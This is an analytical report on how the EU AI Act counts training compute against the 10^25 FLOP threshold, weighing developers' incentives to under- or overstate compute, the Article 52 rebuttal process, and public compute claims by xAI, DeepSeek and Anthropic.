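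Honest developers need some margin for error. The Commission mentions estimates made before training is complete, when developers can't know exactly how the run will go. They may also have generated synthetic data with another company's model without knowing the model's size, or bought data without knowing how many samples the seller discarded. If the margin were very narrow, a developer could break the rules because a supplier kept its methods secret.

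The overall margin of 30% was new in the final guidelines. The draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), allowed reasonable estimates for synthetic data when precise information was impractical to get. It also presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. That rule covered small simplifications, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30% margin. Still, the final version is more generous, and it adds exemptions for distillation parents and auxiliary models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes the result as a more streamlined approach.

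Because the margin applies to the total, a regulator can miss an omitted category. Suppose the example developer keeps its synthetic data private, leaves out the compute used to generate it and reports 9.8×10^24. The true total is about 15% higher, which is well within the margin, even though the developer should have counted that compute. An investigator would find the omission by asking for each part separately, but could accept the estimate after looking only at the total.

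To prove bad faith, the Commission would need something like an internal message with a higher estimate. Developers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty, which makes it harder to invent a justification later. But the annex does not require them to record the estimates they rejected. An error of more than 30% would look worse, though the developer could still argue that the mistake was honest. The Commission could fine the developer for negligence even so.

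One low report proves little. If honest estimates are correct on average and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15%, about 95% of them fall within 30% of the true value. An honest developer whose model took 1.1×10^25 FLOP would then report less than 10^25 about 27% of the time. Five such reports in a row from one developer would be much more suspicious, with a probability of about one in 670 if the errors were independent. The errors probably would not be independent, though, because a company that uses the same flawed method each time will repeat the same error.

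Developers can also ask the regulator about doubtful cases. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. A developer that decided a large, debatable item in its own favour without asking would have a weaker claim to good faith.

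### Compute that the total misses

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 article, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, that the uncounted work has a large and growing effect on what models can do, which would make the exemptions matter more. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so counting only the main run missed little. Since then, developers have come to rely more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training in reasoning. Google DeepMind has an interest in the debate because its models are subject to these rules, but the article's examples can be judged on their merits.

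DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much as pre-training, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

The article's main example of reasoning training compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI was not certain that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also spent more time on each answer, so training may not explain the whole gain.

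Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months at the time, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in about half a year. Growth that fast cannot last long, but it means that how the rules count reinforcement learning could soon matter more than how they count pre-training.

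The Commission's rules count reasoning training and private synthetic data, but some of the FLOPs counted may improve a model much more than others. With distillation, the total leaves out the compute used to train the parent model, so a developer can make a capable student model and truthfully report a total far below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have to notice such a model before designating it.

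Outsiders' estimates may not expose an omission either. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training compute but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. Even with full information about the example model, it would arrive at 9.8×10^24, the same figure a developer would report if it wrongly left out the compute used to generate its private data.

### The case for simple rules

AI companies have argued for flexible methods and a short list of things to count. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends that developers choose a method to suit the situation. They could start with a rough hardware estimate and calculate more precisely only if the result is close to a threshold. This would save work for developers whose models are clearly above or below it.

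The Frontier Model Forum would also leave out recomputed results and discarded versions of a model, exclusions similar to the Commission's. But the developer decides what belongs to a discarded version, so it could leave a lot of work out of the count. The Forum would have developers report only the best of several variants of a model every six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive and provide little extra information.

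*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the 2025 draft, asked the Commission to exclude synthetic data from the compute count. It argued that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the parts they use is technically infeasible. The final rule avoids that problem because developers count every sample they generated, used or not. But it requires them to keep records of the generation work, which may be difficult if several teams share the same chips and data.

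The submission also pointed out that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, so figures from different companies might not be comparable. It asked the Commission to accept robust estimates and support international standards. This is a fair argument for some flexibility, because strict rules that few companies can follow would produce precise-looking figures based on guesses, and small developers would struggle most to comply.

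Counting everything could also discourage useful work. According to the submission, a company modifying a model just below 10^25 might avoid small safety improvements that would take it over the threshold. The example developer would face the same problem at 9.8×10^24 if it wanted to use another 0.3×10^24 to make its model safer. An exemption for safety training would help, but Erben and colleagues advise against one because safety training is often hard to distinguish from training that makes a model more capable. With an exemption, developers could relabel ordinary training as safety work.

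### Rules that would leave less room

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report the results of both estimation methods and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For results of 8.4×10^24 and 1.18×10^25, the mean is about 9.96×10^24. A developer that lowered one figure by 20% would lower the mean by only about 11%, and the regulator might question the gap between the two figures. To lower the mean by the full 20%, the developer would have to lower both figures by 20%.

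Under the same study's proposal, developers could leave smaller techniques out of detailed tracking if together they made up less than 20% of training compute, though the regulator could still ask for them. The rationale is that thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so errors of this size matter little. That is reasonable for most models, but it would give developers near a threshold another way to get below it. A developer with a total of 1.2×10^25 FLOP could leave out almost 2.4×10^24 and report about 9.6×10^24, which is under a 10^25 threshold.

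A breakdown by type of work would probably be more useful. The Commission could ask for separate figures for pre-training, post-training, synthetic data, distillation and merged models, with a zero for any work the developer didn't do. The example developer could then hide its private synthetic data only by entering a false zero, which is much harder to defend than a low total. The requirement would work only if it covered developers slightly below the threshold, because they don't send notifications.

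The Commission could also require notification whenever the upper end of the margin reached 10^25. This would lower the effective threshold to 7.7×10^24, so a developer that slanted its figure from 1.1×10^25 down to 9.5×10^24 would still have to notify the Commission. But a developer at 8×10^24 would have a new reason to report slightly less. The rule would work better if notification led only to a closer look at the figures, and the systemic-risk duties still began at 10^25.

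For distillation, the Commission could count the compute used to run the parent model but not the compute used to train it. Counting both would put every small student of a very large parent above the threshold, however limited the student's abilities. The Commission could also count the compute a developer used to generate synthetic data, even if the developer later published the data, although some developers might then stop sharing their datasets.

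Tighter rules would make slanted estimates easier to challenge, but they would also close some of the legal ways to stay below the threshold. A developer that can now truthfully report 9.8×10^24 FLOP by publishing its synthetic data has no reason to lie. If the Commission counted the compute used to generate that data anyway, the developer would have to comply with the systemic-risk duties, cut its training or report a false figure.

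## Contesting the systemic-risk classification instead of reporting less

Article 52 of the AI Act lets a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP report the true figure and argue that the model should not be subject to the systemic-risk duties. This gives developers of unremarkable models a lawful alternative to under-reporting. But a developer that contests the classification has to tell the regulator about the model and comply with the duties until it gets an answer.

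### From notification to decision

The procedure starts when the developer notifies the European Commission, which expects notice as soon as the developer can reasonably foresee that its model is likely to cross the threshold. This may be before the model exists. The example developer, whose total is 1.13×10^25 FLOP including its private synthetic data, would report 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the text as it stood in July 2026, requires developers to submit any rebuttal of the classification with their notification. A developer that notifies before training therefore has to argue from forecasts. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main run that a model will exceed the threshold, and they warn that information from this stage may be of little use for assessing risk. They propose that developers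 send more detail after training and again when the model is final, but Article 52 has no such stages.

The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. Before rejecting them, it must send the developer a draft decision, let the developer respond and provide access to the Commission's file. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of these steps.

The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the rebuttal. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. If it rejects the rebuttal, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification, so a developer that did nothing to comply while it waited has been in breach since then.

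The Commission can also reverse an acceptance. The developer must notify it again if the facts behind its decision change substantially, or if the developer learns that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Suppose the example developer wins its case and then adds reinforcement learning that raises the model's score on a hard science test from 55% to 80%. It would probably have to notify the Commission again, although the guidelines do not define a substantial change.

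A developer that successfully contests the classification can still have its model designated later. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include benchmark results and the number of users. Six months after designation, the developer may request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

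Article 52 offers reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII. It offers no equivalent to a developer whose rebuttal failed, or to one whose model the Commission designated because the developer failed to notify it. A developer that files a weak rebuttal may therefore have no other clear way to contest the classification except going to court.

### What a rebuttal has to show

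The burden of proof is on the developer. The Commission asks for well-supported arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. It does not define "manifestly", but the word seems to exclude close cases. A developer would probably lose if its model is slightly behind the leaders on most tests, but has a reasonable case if the model is far behind on nearly all of them.

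A developer can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but still presents no systemic risk. The second argument looks very hard to win. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because in its view the risk remains and the developer must keep managing it. A developer that has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons can count that work towards its Article 55 duties, but the duties still apply. The guidelines give no example of a model with high-impact capabilities for which the second argument would succeed.

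It may be hard to tell a safeguard from a missing capability. If a developer removes virology papers from its training data, the model may never learn much about viruses. The developer could call this a limit on the model's capabilities, and the Commission lists data curation among the information worth including. But the Commission could equally call the filtering a safeguard and disregard it.

To show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, the developer should include the model's results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) or a forecast of them, which it could make by extrapolating from tests of smaller models. The Commission strongly advises adding information about anything else that affects capability, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model will use. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the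 time of notification and considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold.

Comparing a model with the best models at the time of notification puts developers who notify early at a disadvantage. If a developer notifies in January and releases its model in September, the Commission compares the forecast with January's best models, although September's will probably be better. The two-week deadline is meant to prevent developers from waiting, but it starts when a developer knows that it will cross the threshold, and a developer can delay finding out.

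### Reasons to understate compute and capability in a rebuttal

A developer that has already notified the Commission and doesn't contest the classification gains nothing by reporting 1.4×10^25 instead of 1.8×10^25, because its duties are the same either way. A developer that does contest it might gain, since the lower figure makes the model look 40% over the threshold rather than 80%, and the true value would still be within the Commission's 30% margin. The gain is probably small for most developers, because both figures are tiny next to the compute of the largest models. It would be larger if officials gave more weight to how far the model is above the threshold than to how far it is below the largest models.

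Benchmark results are more tempting to manipulate. A developer can make its model look weak without inventing scores, for example by choosing tests the model does badly on, testing it before the last stage of training, or giving it little time to reason and no tools. AI researchers call this sandbagging. Forecasts are even easier to slant. If the engineers expect a score between 60% and 80%, the developer can submit 60%, and nobody can show that this was wrong until the model exists.

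Marketing limits how much a developer can understate a model's capabilities, because companies want to publish high scores and the Commission can read their launch announcements. The Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself since August 2026, as Stan reported. A developer is therefore more likely to get away with a low forecast, or with low scores on tests that customers don't follow, than with a low score on a famous benchmark.

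The Commission could make selective testing harder by naming the benchmarks it wants. The Act allows it to specify how to assess high-impact capabilities, but it does not seem likely to do so soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised", although it was unclear whether that ruled them out for the year.

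A developer that understates its compute also has a reason to understate its model's scores. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, so reporting the scores honestly could attract attention, while understating them too would make the model look ordinary.

Some developers will not want to contest the classification, because they would have to argue in writing that their own model is not among the most advanced. The filing is confidential, but the Act requires a public list of systemic-risk models, and if a model known to be above 10^25 FLOP is missing from it, competitors can guess why. A start-up raising money on the promise of a leading model may prefer to pay for compliance.

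### Three choices for the example developer

The example developer can notify the Commission and comply, notify it and contest the classification, or leave out the compute used to generate its private synthetic data, record 9.8×10^24 FLOP and not notify. The amounts that follow are illustrative. Assume again that the systemic-risk duties cost €5 million. The developer spends €2 million of this before release and €3 million evenly over the following two years, or €125,000 a month. Preparing a rebuttal costs €200,000, and the Commission decides six months after release. The maximum fine is €15 million, as before.

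| Choice | Cost to the developer | What the AI Office learns | If the AI Office investigates later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify and comply | €5 million | Compute, method and safety work | An honest developer has nothing to hide |
| Notify and contest | €2.95 million if accepted, €5.2 million if rejected | The same, plus evidence of capability | The Commission can reverse an acceptance that relied on misleading evidence |
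| Record 9.8×10^24 and stay silent | Nothing if undetected, up to €20 million if caught | Nothing until it asks | Designation, backdated duties and a possible fine |

A developer that contests the classification still pays the €2 million before release and another €750,000 while it waits. Winning then saves the remaining €2.25 million, so a €200,000 rebuttal is worth filing if the chance of success is above about 9%. If the Commission took 18 months, winning would save only €750,000 and the chance would have to exceed 27%. A decision before release would save much more, because the developer could also avoid part of the first €2 million.

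A silent developer that gets caught pays €20 million, which covers the maximum fine and the €5 million of compliance work it must still do. If the only alternative were to comply, silence would be cheaper on average when the chance of being caught and punished was below 25%, as calculated earlier. If the developer can also contest the classification and has a 50% chance of winning, contesting costs €4.08 million on average, and silence is cheaper only if the chance of being caught and punished is below about 20%.

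On these assumptions, the right to contest deters only a little under-reporting. It would deter more if filing a rebuttal suspended the duties. The average cost of contesting would then fall to €2.7 million, and the threshold below which staying silent pays would be 13.5%. A good argument against suspension is that developers of the most dangerous models could file hopeless rebuttals to gain time, and would have no duty to assess or reduce the risks in the meantime.

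A developer that doesn't notify the Commission also gives up its best defence, because a rebuttal has to accompany a notification. It could still oppose designation, since Article 52 refers to unnotified models "presenting systemic risks" and says only that the Commission may designate them. But the Commission could fine it for failing to notify, even if its model was harmless and its rebuttal would have succeeded.

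Staying silent has become harder since the AI Office began sending formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects developers to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria by now. If the AI Office asks the example developer for its training compute, the developer has to either admit the omission or submit 9.8×10^24 FLOP. Submitting that figure would add a second ground for a fine, supplying incorrect information, to the existing failure to notify.

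The comparison differs for other developers. An open-weight developer gains more from a successful rebuttal, because a model that loses the systemic-risk classification can qualify for the open-source exemption again. A large laboratory has almost no chance of winning for its flagship, but might win for a small, cheap model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The example developer also still has the legal option of publishing its synthetic data.

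### No public decisions so far

The 50% chance of success above is a guess, because no official source shows how any case has ended. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither that list nor any rebuttal, acceptance, rejection or designation appears to be public.

Developers may still have filed rebuttals that never became public, because the European Commission keeps filings confidential and Article 52 does not require it to publish its decisions on rebuttals. The AI Office must have some idea of which models are classified as systemic-risk, since it sent their developers extra questions.

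Secrecy about past challenges makes contesting the classification less attractive, because developers can't find out how far a successful challenger's model was behind the leading models or how long the Commission took to decide. The Commission could publish anonymous summaries that give a rough compute figure and the gap in benchmark scores. These would help honest developers judge their chances, but would also show others which scores to aim for.

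Waiting times may depend on staffing. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. If a quarter of them worked only on rebuttals, and each case took two people three months, the unit could decide about 18 cases a year. That would be enough for now if few developers contested their classification, but probably not if most of the tens of models expected to cross the threshold in 2026 came with a rebuttal.

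### Rebuttals as the threshold ages

More developers should have a good case for exemption each year, because the threshold has stayed the same while the largest models have grown. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models of the time. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times as much as the example model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the 10^27 figure when he criticised a proposed American cutoff at 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

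The Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level, so the legal threshold rises as the leading models improve. A model trained with 1.13×10^25 FLOP would have had a weak case for exemption in 2023 and should have a much stronger one now.

But the same amount of compute now produces a better model than it did in 2023. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, as research cited earlier found, three years of progress are equivalent to 16 times as much compute. The example model would then perform about as well as a 2023 model trained with 1.8×10^26 FLOP. It could be well ahead of any model legislators had seen when they set the threshold, yet far enough behind today's leading models for its developer to rebut the classification successfully.

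Whether it should succeed depends on what the rules are for. Erben and colleagues ask whether the threshold is meant to give regulators an early look at new capabilities or to catch every model above a certain level. Comparing models with the current leaders suits the first purpose but not the second, since a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can still do so after a better model comes out. They respond that society adapts, partly by using newer models for defence, so a given capability may become less dangerous with time. That seems plausible for large companies that update their software quickly, but less so for a small hospital that doesn't.

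Designation would not fully close this gap, because it also depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models. A little-used model that poses an older kind of danger might not qualify.

Article 52 treats successful rebuttals as exceptions, but the Commission may have trouble keeping them rare. If most models above the threshold are far behind the leaders, it can accept many rebuttals or apply the word "manifestly" so strictly that few succeed. Accepting many would take a lot of staff time. Suppose the example developer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%. If the decision took six months, staying silent would benefit the developer only if its chance of being caught was below about 16%. If the decision took 18 months, that figure would rise to about 23%, close to the 25% for a developer that cannot contest at all. A long queue could therefore cancel most of the benefit of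 a stronger case.

### The debate over raising the threshold

A higher threshold would exempt all these models at once, without developers having to file rebuttals. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP because they expect the current threshold to capture too many models, including older ones that probably present no systemic risk. They would aim to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. At 10^26, the example developer would have no compute-based duty to notify and no reason to hide its synthetic data. Developers slightly above 10^26 would have that incentive instead, but they have larger budgets and can more easily afford to comply.

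The study also suggests tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at one-tenth of it. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, this also gives 10^26. But every other developer's duties would then depend on one company's reported figure. If that company announced 2×10^27 when it had used 10^27, the threshold would double, and models trained with between 1×10^26 and 2×10^26 FLOP would fall below it. The study's other version, based on the growth trend across leading models, would be harder for one company to distort.

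Governments and experts with different aims have supported a change. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has often warned about the dangers of advanced AI, was among the experts who favoured revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. When Bertuzzi's report came out, the Act already had a rebuttal clause, and the Commission had published its detailed guidelines less than two weeks earlier.

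The main argument on the other side is that algorithms are improving, so a threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of capability should fall over time. Frequent changes would also make planning difficult, because a developer that reserves chips in spring for a training run in autumn needs to know which rules will apply. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how the Act balances adaptability with legal predictability.

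The European Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary. Legislators wrote in recital 111 (reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, a copy of part of the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman) that the threshold should change to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and that benchmarks should supplement it.

It is less clear what the Commission will do and when. In 2025 it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules, and the official text of Article 52 shows no amendment from the 2026 changes to the Act. According to LexisNexis, the internal note of February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later the Commission had not committed to an update, and it does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

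A developer that expects a higher threshold may stay silent until it arrives, hoping that nobody will pursue an old breach at 1.13×10^25 FLOP, but it would also save less money by doing so. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 six months after the example model's release, and this ended the duties, full compliance would have cost €2.75 million instead of €5 million. Assuming that the Commission still punished breaches of the old threshold, silence would then save money on average only if the chance of being caught was below about 15%.

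## Why some developers overstate compute

A developer may want to report a low training-compute figure to the European Commission and a high one to investors. A high figure can trigger regulatory duties, but investors, customers, job applicants and governments may take it as a sign of what the company can build. The estimate in a notification to the Commission is confidential, so hardly anyone outside the Commission could compare it with the company's public claims.

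### Who a large figure impresses

Investors have the most reason to care about a developer's compute, because they often must value the company before its next model exists. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective shareholders that its ability to develop leading models depended on "enormous and increasing quantities" of compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

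Even a slightly higher valuation can be worth millions to a company's existing owners. Suppose a start-up worth €500 million raises €100 million by selling new shares. The new investors should get 16.7% of the company. If an exaggerated claim about compute persuades them that the company is worth €525 million before the investment, they get only 16%, and the existing owners gain about €4 million at their expense. That is close to the €5 million assumed earlier as the cost of the systemic-risk duties.

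Investors do not always welcome more compute, though, because it is expensive. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion.

Customers probably care less about compute, since they can try a model and compare its price with others. Researchers looking for a job may want to know how many chips they would have for experiments, and a government may favour a company that promises a very large data centre. These audiences mostly hear about chips, gigawatts and dollars, so a company can make its training runs seem larger than they are without stating a FLOP figure.

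### How a claim can mislead without a false number

The example developer's main run took 9.0×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The developer could calculate a much higher figure for the same run by using a different peak speed for its Nvidia H100 chips.

Nvidia advertises several peak speeds for the same chip. The 989 trillion FLOP per second used so far applies to 16-bit numbers. The speed doubles for 8-bit numbers, and doubles again with "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if enough of the model's values are zero in a fixed pattern. Developers seldom use sparsity to train large models.

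| Assumption about the same run | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, 40% utilisation | 9.0×10^24 |
| 16-bit speed with sparsity, 40% utilisation | 1.8×10^25 |
| 16-bit speed, 100% utilisation | 2.2×10^25 |
| 8-bit speed with sparsity, 40% utilisation | 3.6×10^25 |
| 8-bit speed with sparsity, 100% utilisation | 9.0×10^25 |

The highest result is ten times the lowest, even though the chip's maker published every speed in the table. A company could truthfully advertise a cluster's peak speed with sparsity, and readers who multiplied that speed by the length of the training run would themselves overestimate the compute used.

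Cluster size is also a poor guide to the compute used to train any one model. OpenAI has disclosed the total electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. But a company uses its chips to run experiments and answer users' questions as well as to train models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much compute the largest developers devote to each.

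Some announced capacity doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not started. An investor who saw only the total might think Anthropic already had the chips.

### xAI's claims about Colossus and Grok

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has made some of the most prominent public claims about compute. In September 2024 Musk announced that its Colossus data centre had 100,000 H100 chips, called it "the most powerful AI training system in the world" and promised to double its size within months, according to Fortune (2024). The company later stood behind part of this in a legal document. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before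 selling shares to the public, gives the same approximate number of chips and the same construction time of 122 days.

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about three days to perform 10^25 FLOP. A company with a cluster of that size could therefore train a model far above the EU threshold, but the cluster's size is little help in working out whether a given model took 10^25 FLOP or 3×10^26.

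When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it had used ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with that. It estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6×10^26 FLOP, 12 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o and 15 times as much as Grok 2. But Epoch AI based its Grok figures partly on statements by xAI and Musk, so if xAI had exaggerated the length of the training run, its Grok 3 estimate might be too high as well.

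The evidence on Grok 4 is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, but calls the xAI statements it relied on "often vague". It has also listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. H100s running for 246 million hours would reach that total only if they averaged 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. At 40%, the total would be 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Either total could be right, and neither is evidence that xAI lied.

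Musk's January 2026 claim that a second data centre, Colossus 2, had reached one gigawatt looks more like an overstatement. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the power available to the site's computing equipment at 239 megawatts in January, 490 in April and 946 in June. Musk's figure was about four times too high if it referred to equipment already running, but nearly right as a forecast for June. No public evidence shows that he meant to deceive anyone, and he may have been describing the site's planned size.

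SpaceX was more precise with prospective shareholders. It reported a combined 1.0 gigawatt for the two Colossus sites at the end of March, and explained that this figure refers to installed chips and "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". It still called xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", which a reader could take to mean one gigawatt working on one model. The two operating Colossus 2 clusters that SpaceX describes total 430 megawatts. By August, Anthropic and the software company Cursor were also using the site, so not all of its later growth is training compute for Grok.

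### DeepSeek-V3 and a reputation for efficiency

A developer can also impress people with a low figure. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total cost was $5.576 million.

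Many people took DeepSeek's advertised training cost as the cost of creating the model. The figure was accurate for what DeepSeek said it measured, but people repeated it without the explanation. DeepSeek's report said the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also left out staff costs. DeepSeek used a rental price for the chips, so the figure is much lower than the cost of buying the hardware. If each of the 2,048 chips in its cluster cost $30,000, buying them would have cost about $61 million, or 11 times the advertised training cost.

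V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6·P·D formula therefore gives

6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0×10^25, well above the EU threshold.

The hardware method gives a similar answer. An H800 has about the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100, so 2.788 million chip-hours at a plausible 33% utilisation would produce 3.3×10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict that DeepSeek's training would take 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. It predicted a cost of $2.9 million, which was lower than DeepSeek's figure mainly because it assumed a lower price for computation.

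These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. They don't rule out undisclosed work, because they rely on what DeepSeek published about its model. The total may omit the compute used to generate synthetic data. DeepSeek used a version of its R1 reasoning model to generate some of V3's post-training data, and the three entries in the total don't show how much compute this took. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer would have to count that compute if it kept the data private.

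*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 11 times as many, and performed about as well or worse. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of data, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, 11 times as many as V3, which explains the ratio. DeepSeek designed V3 to need fewer operations, so it didn't have to get an implausible amount of work out of each chip.

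Some people nevertheless doubted the figures. In January 2025, DeepSeek's success contributed to a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price in one day. That month Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, without giving evidence, that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about. Scale AI sold services to DeepSeek's American competitors, and investors were asking those competitors why they needed so much money, so some of the sceptics also had a stake in whether the figures were believed.

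DeepSeek's V3 figure could be correct even if the company had 50,000 chips, because it could have trained V3 on only 2,048 of them. Wang's claim concerned the company's total hardware, while the technical report gave the chip-hours for a single model.

DeepSeek had little to gain under EU law from understating V3's compute. The model would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens, three times the reported number, to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But for a developer closer to the threshold, a reputation for efficiency would add to the incentive to under-report. A company that sells itself on efficiency would gain prestige by reporting 9.8×10^24 FLOP instead of 1.13×10^25, as well as avoiding the systemic-risk duties, while a company that sells itself on scale would avoid the duties but lose some prestige.

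### Export controls and hidden hardware

Chinese developers may have another reason to understate their hardware. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips, and the United States restricted that too a year later. A Chinese developer that admitted using smuggled H100s could expose its suppliers and lose access to more chips.

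*Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. A chip shortage gives a company a strong reason to find more efficient methods, so the low figure may be true. But it also gives the company a reason to obtain restricted chips and keep quiet about them, so the figure may be too low.

Hiding the type of chip doesn't necessarily change the training compute. If DeepSeek had used H100s and called them H800s, the number of operations would have been the same. The reported compute would be false only if the company had also left out chips or hours, and nothing public shows that it did. A regulator that finds undeclared hardware should therefore recalculate the compute before concluding that the developer under-reported it.

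Compute figures are also used in political arguments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that DeepSeek's V3 shows export controls cannot fully stop a country from developing models close to the best. A low compute figure for V3 strengthens that argument, while a claim that DeepSeek secretly used many restricted chips suggests that the controls matter and need better enforcement. Governments on either side have reasons to believe the figure that supports their policy.

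### What companies tell shareholders

American securities law makes exaggeration riskier for a company that sells shares. Investors can sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive. For other public statements, including social media posts, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Private companies, including start-ups, are also liable if they mislead investors when selling shares.

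The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, does not guarantee the numbers in company filings. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from the week the company listed its shares, carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. The threat of later lawsuits and penalties restrains companies from overstating their numbers.

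The companies that filed to sell shares in 2026 told investors a lot about their compute, but much of it in units that do not reveal how much was used to train a model. SpaceX reported installed chips and electrical power, while Anthropic reported what it had agreed to spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion was due in the following 12 months. Someone who read only the headline could overestimate Anthropic's current capacity many times over. Two and a half weeks earlier, Forlini had reported a total of $542–567 billion, based on the first public version of the filing. New contracts or a different way of adding them up may explain the gap.

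According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an earlier draft put the cost of building the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. The filed version omits that figure and calls construction costs "considerably lower than industry benchmarks." Companies sometimes delete a figure because their lawyers worry about defending it, but SpaceX may instead have wanted to keep its costs from competitors.

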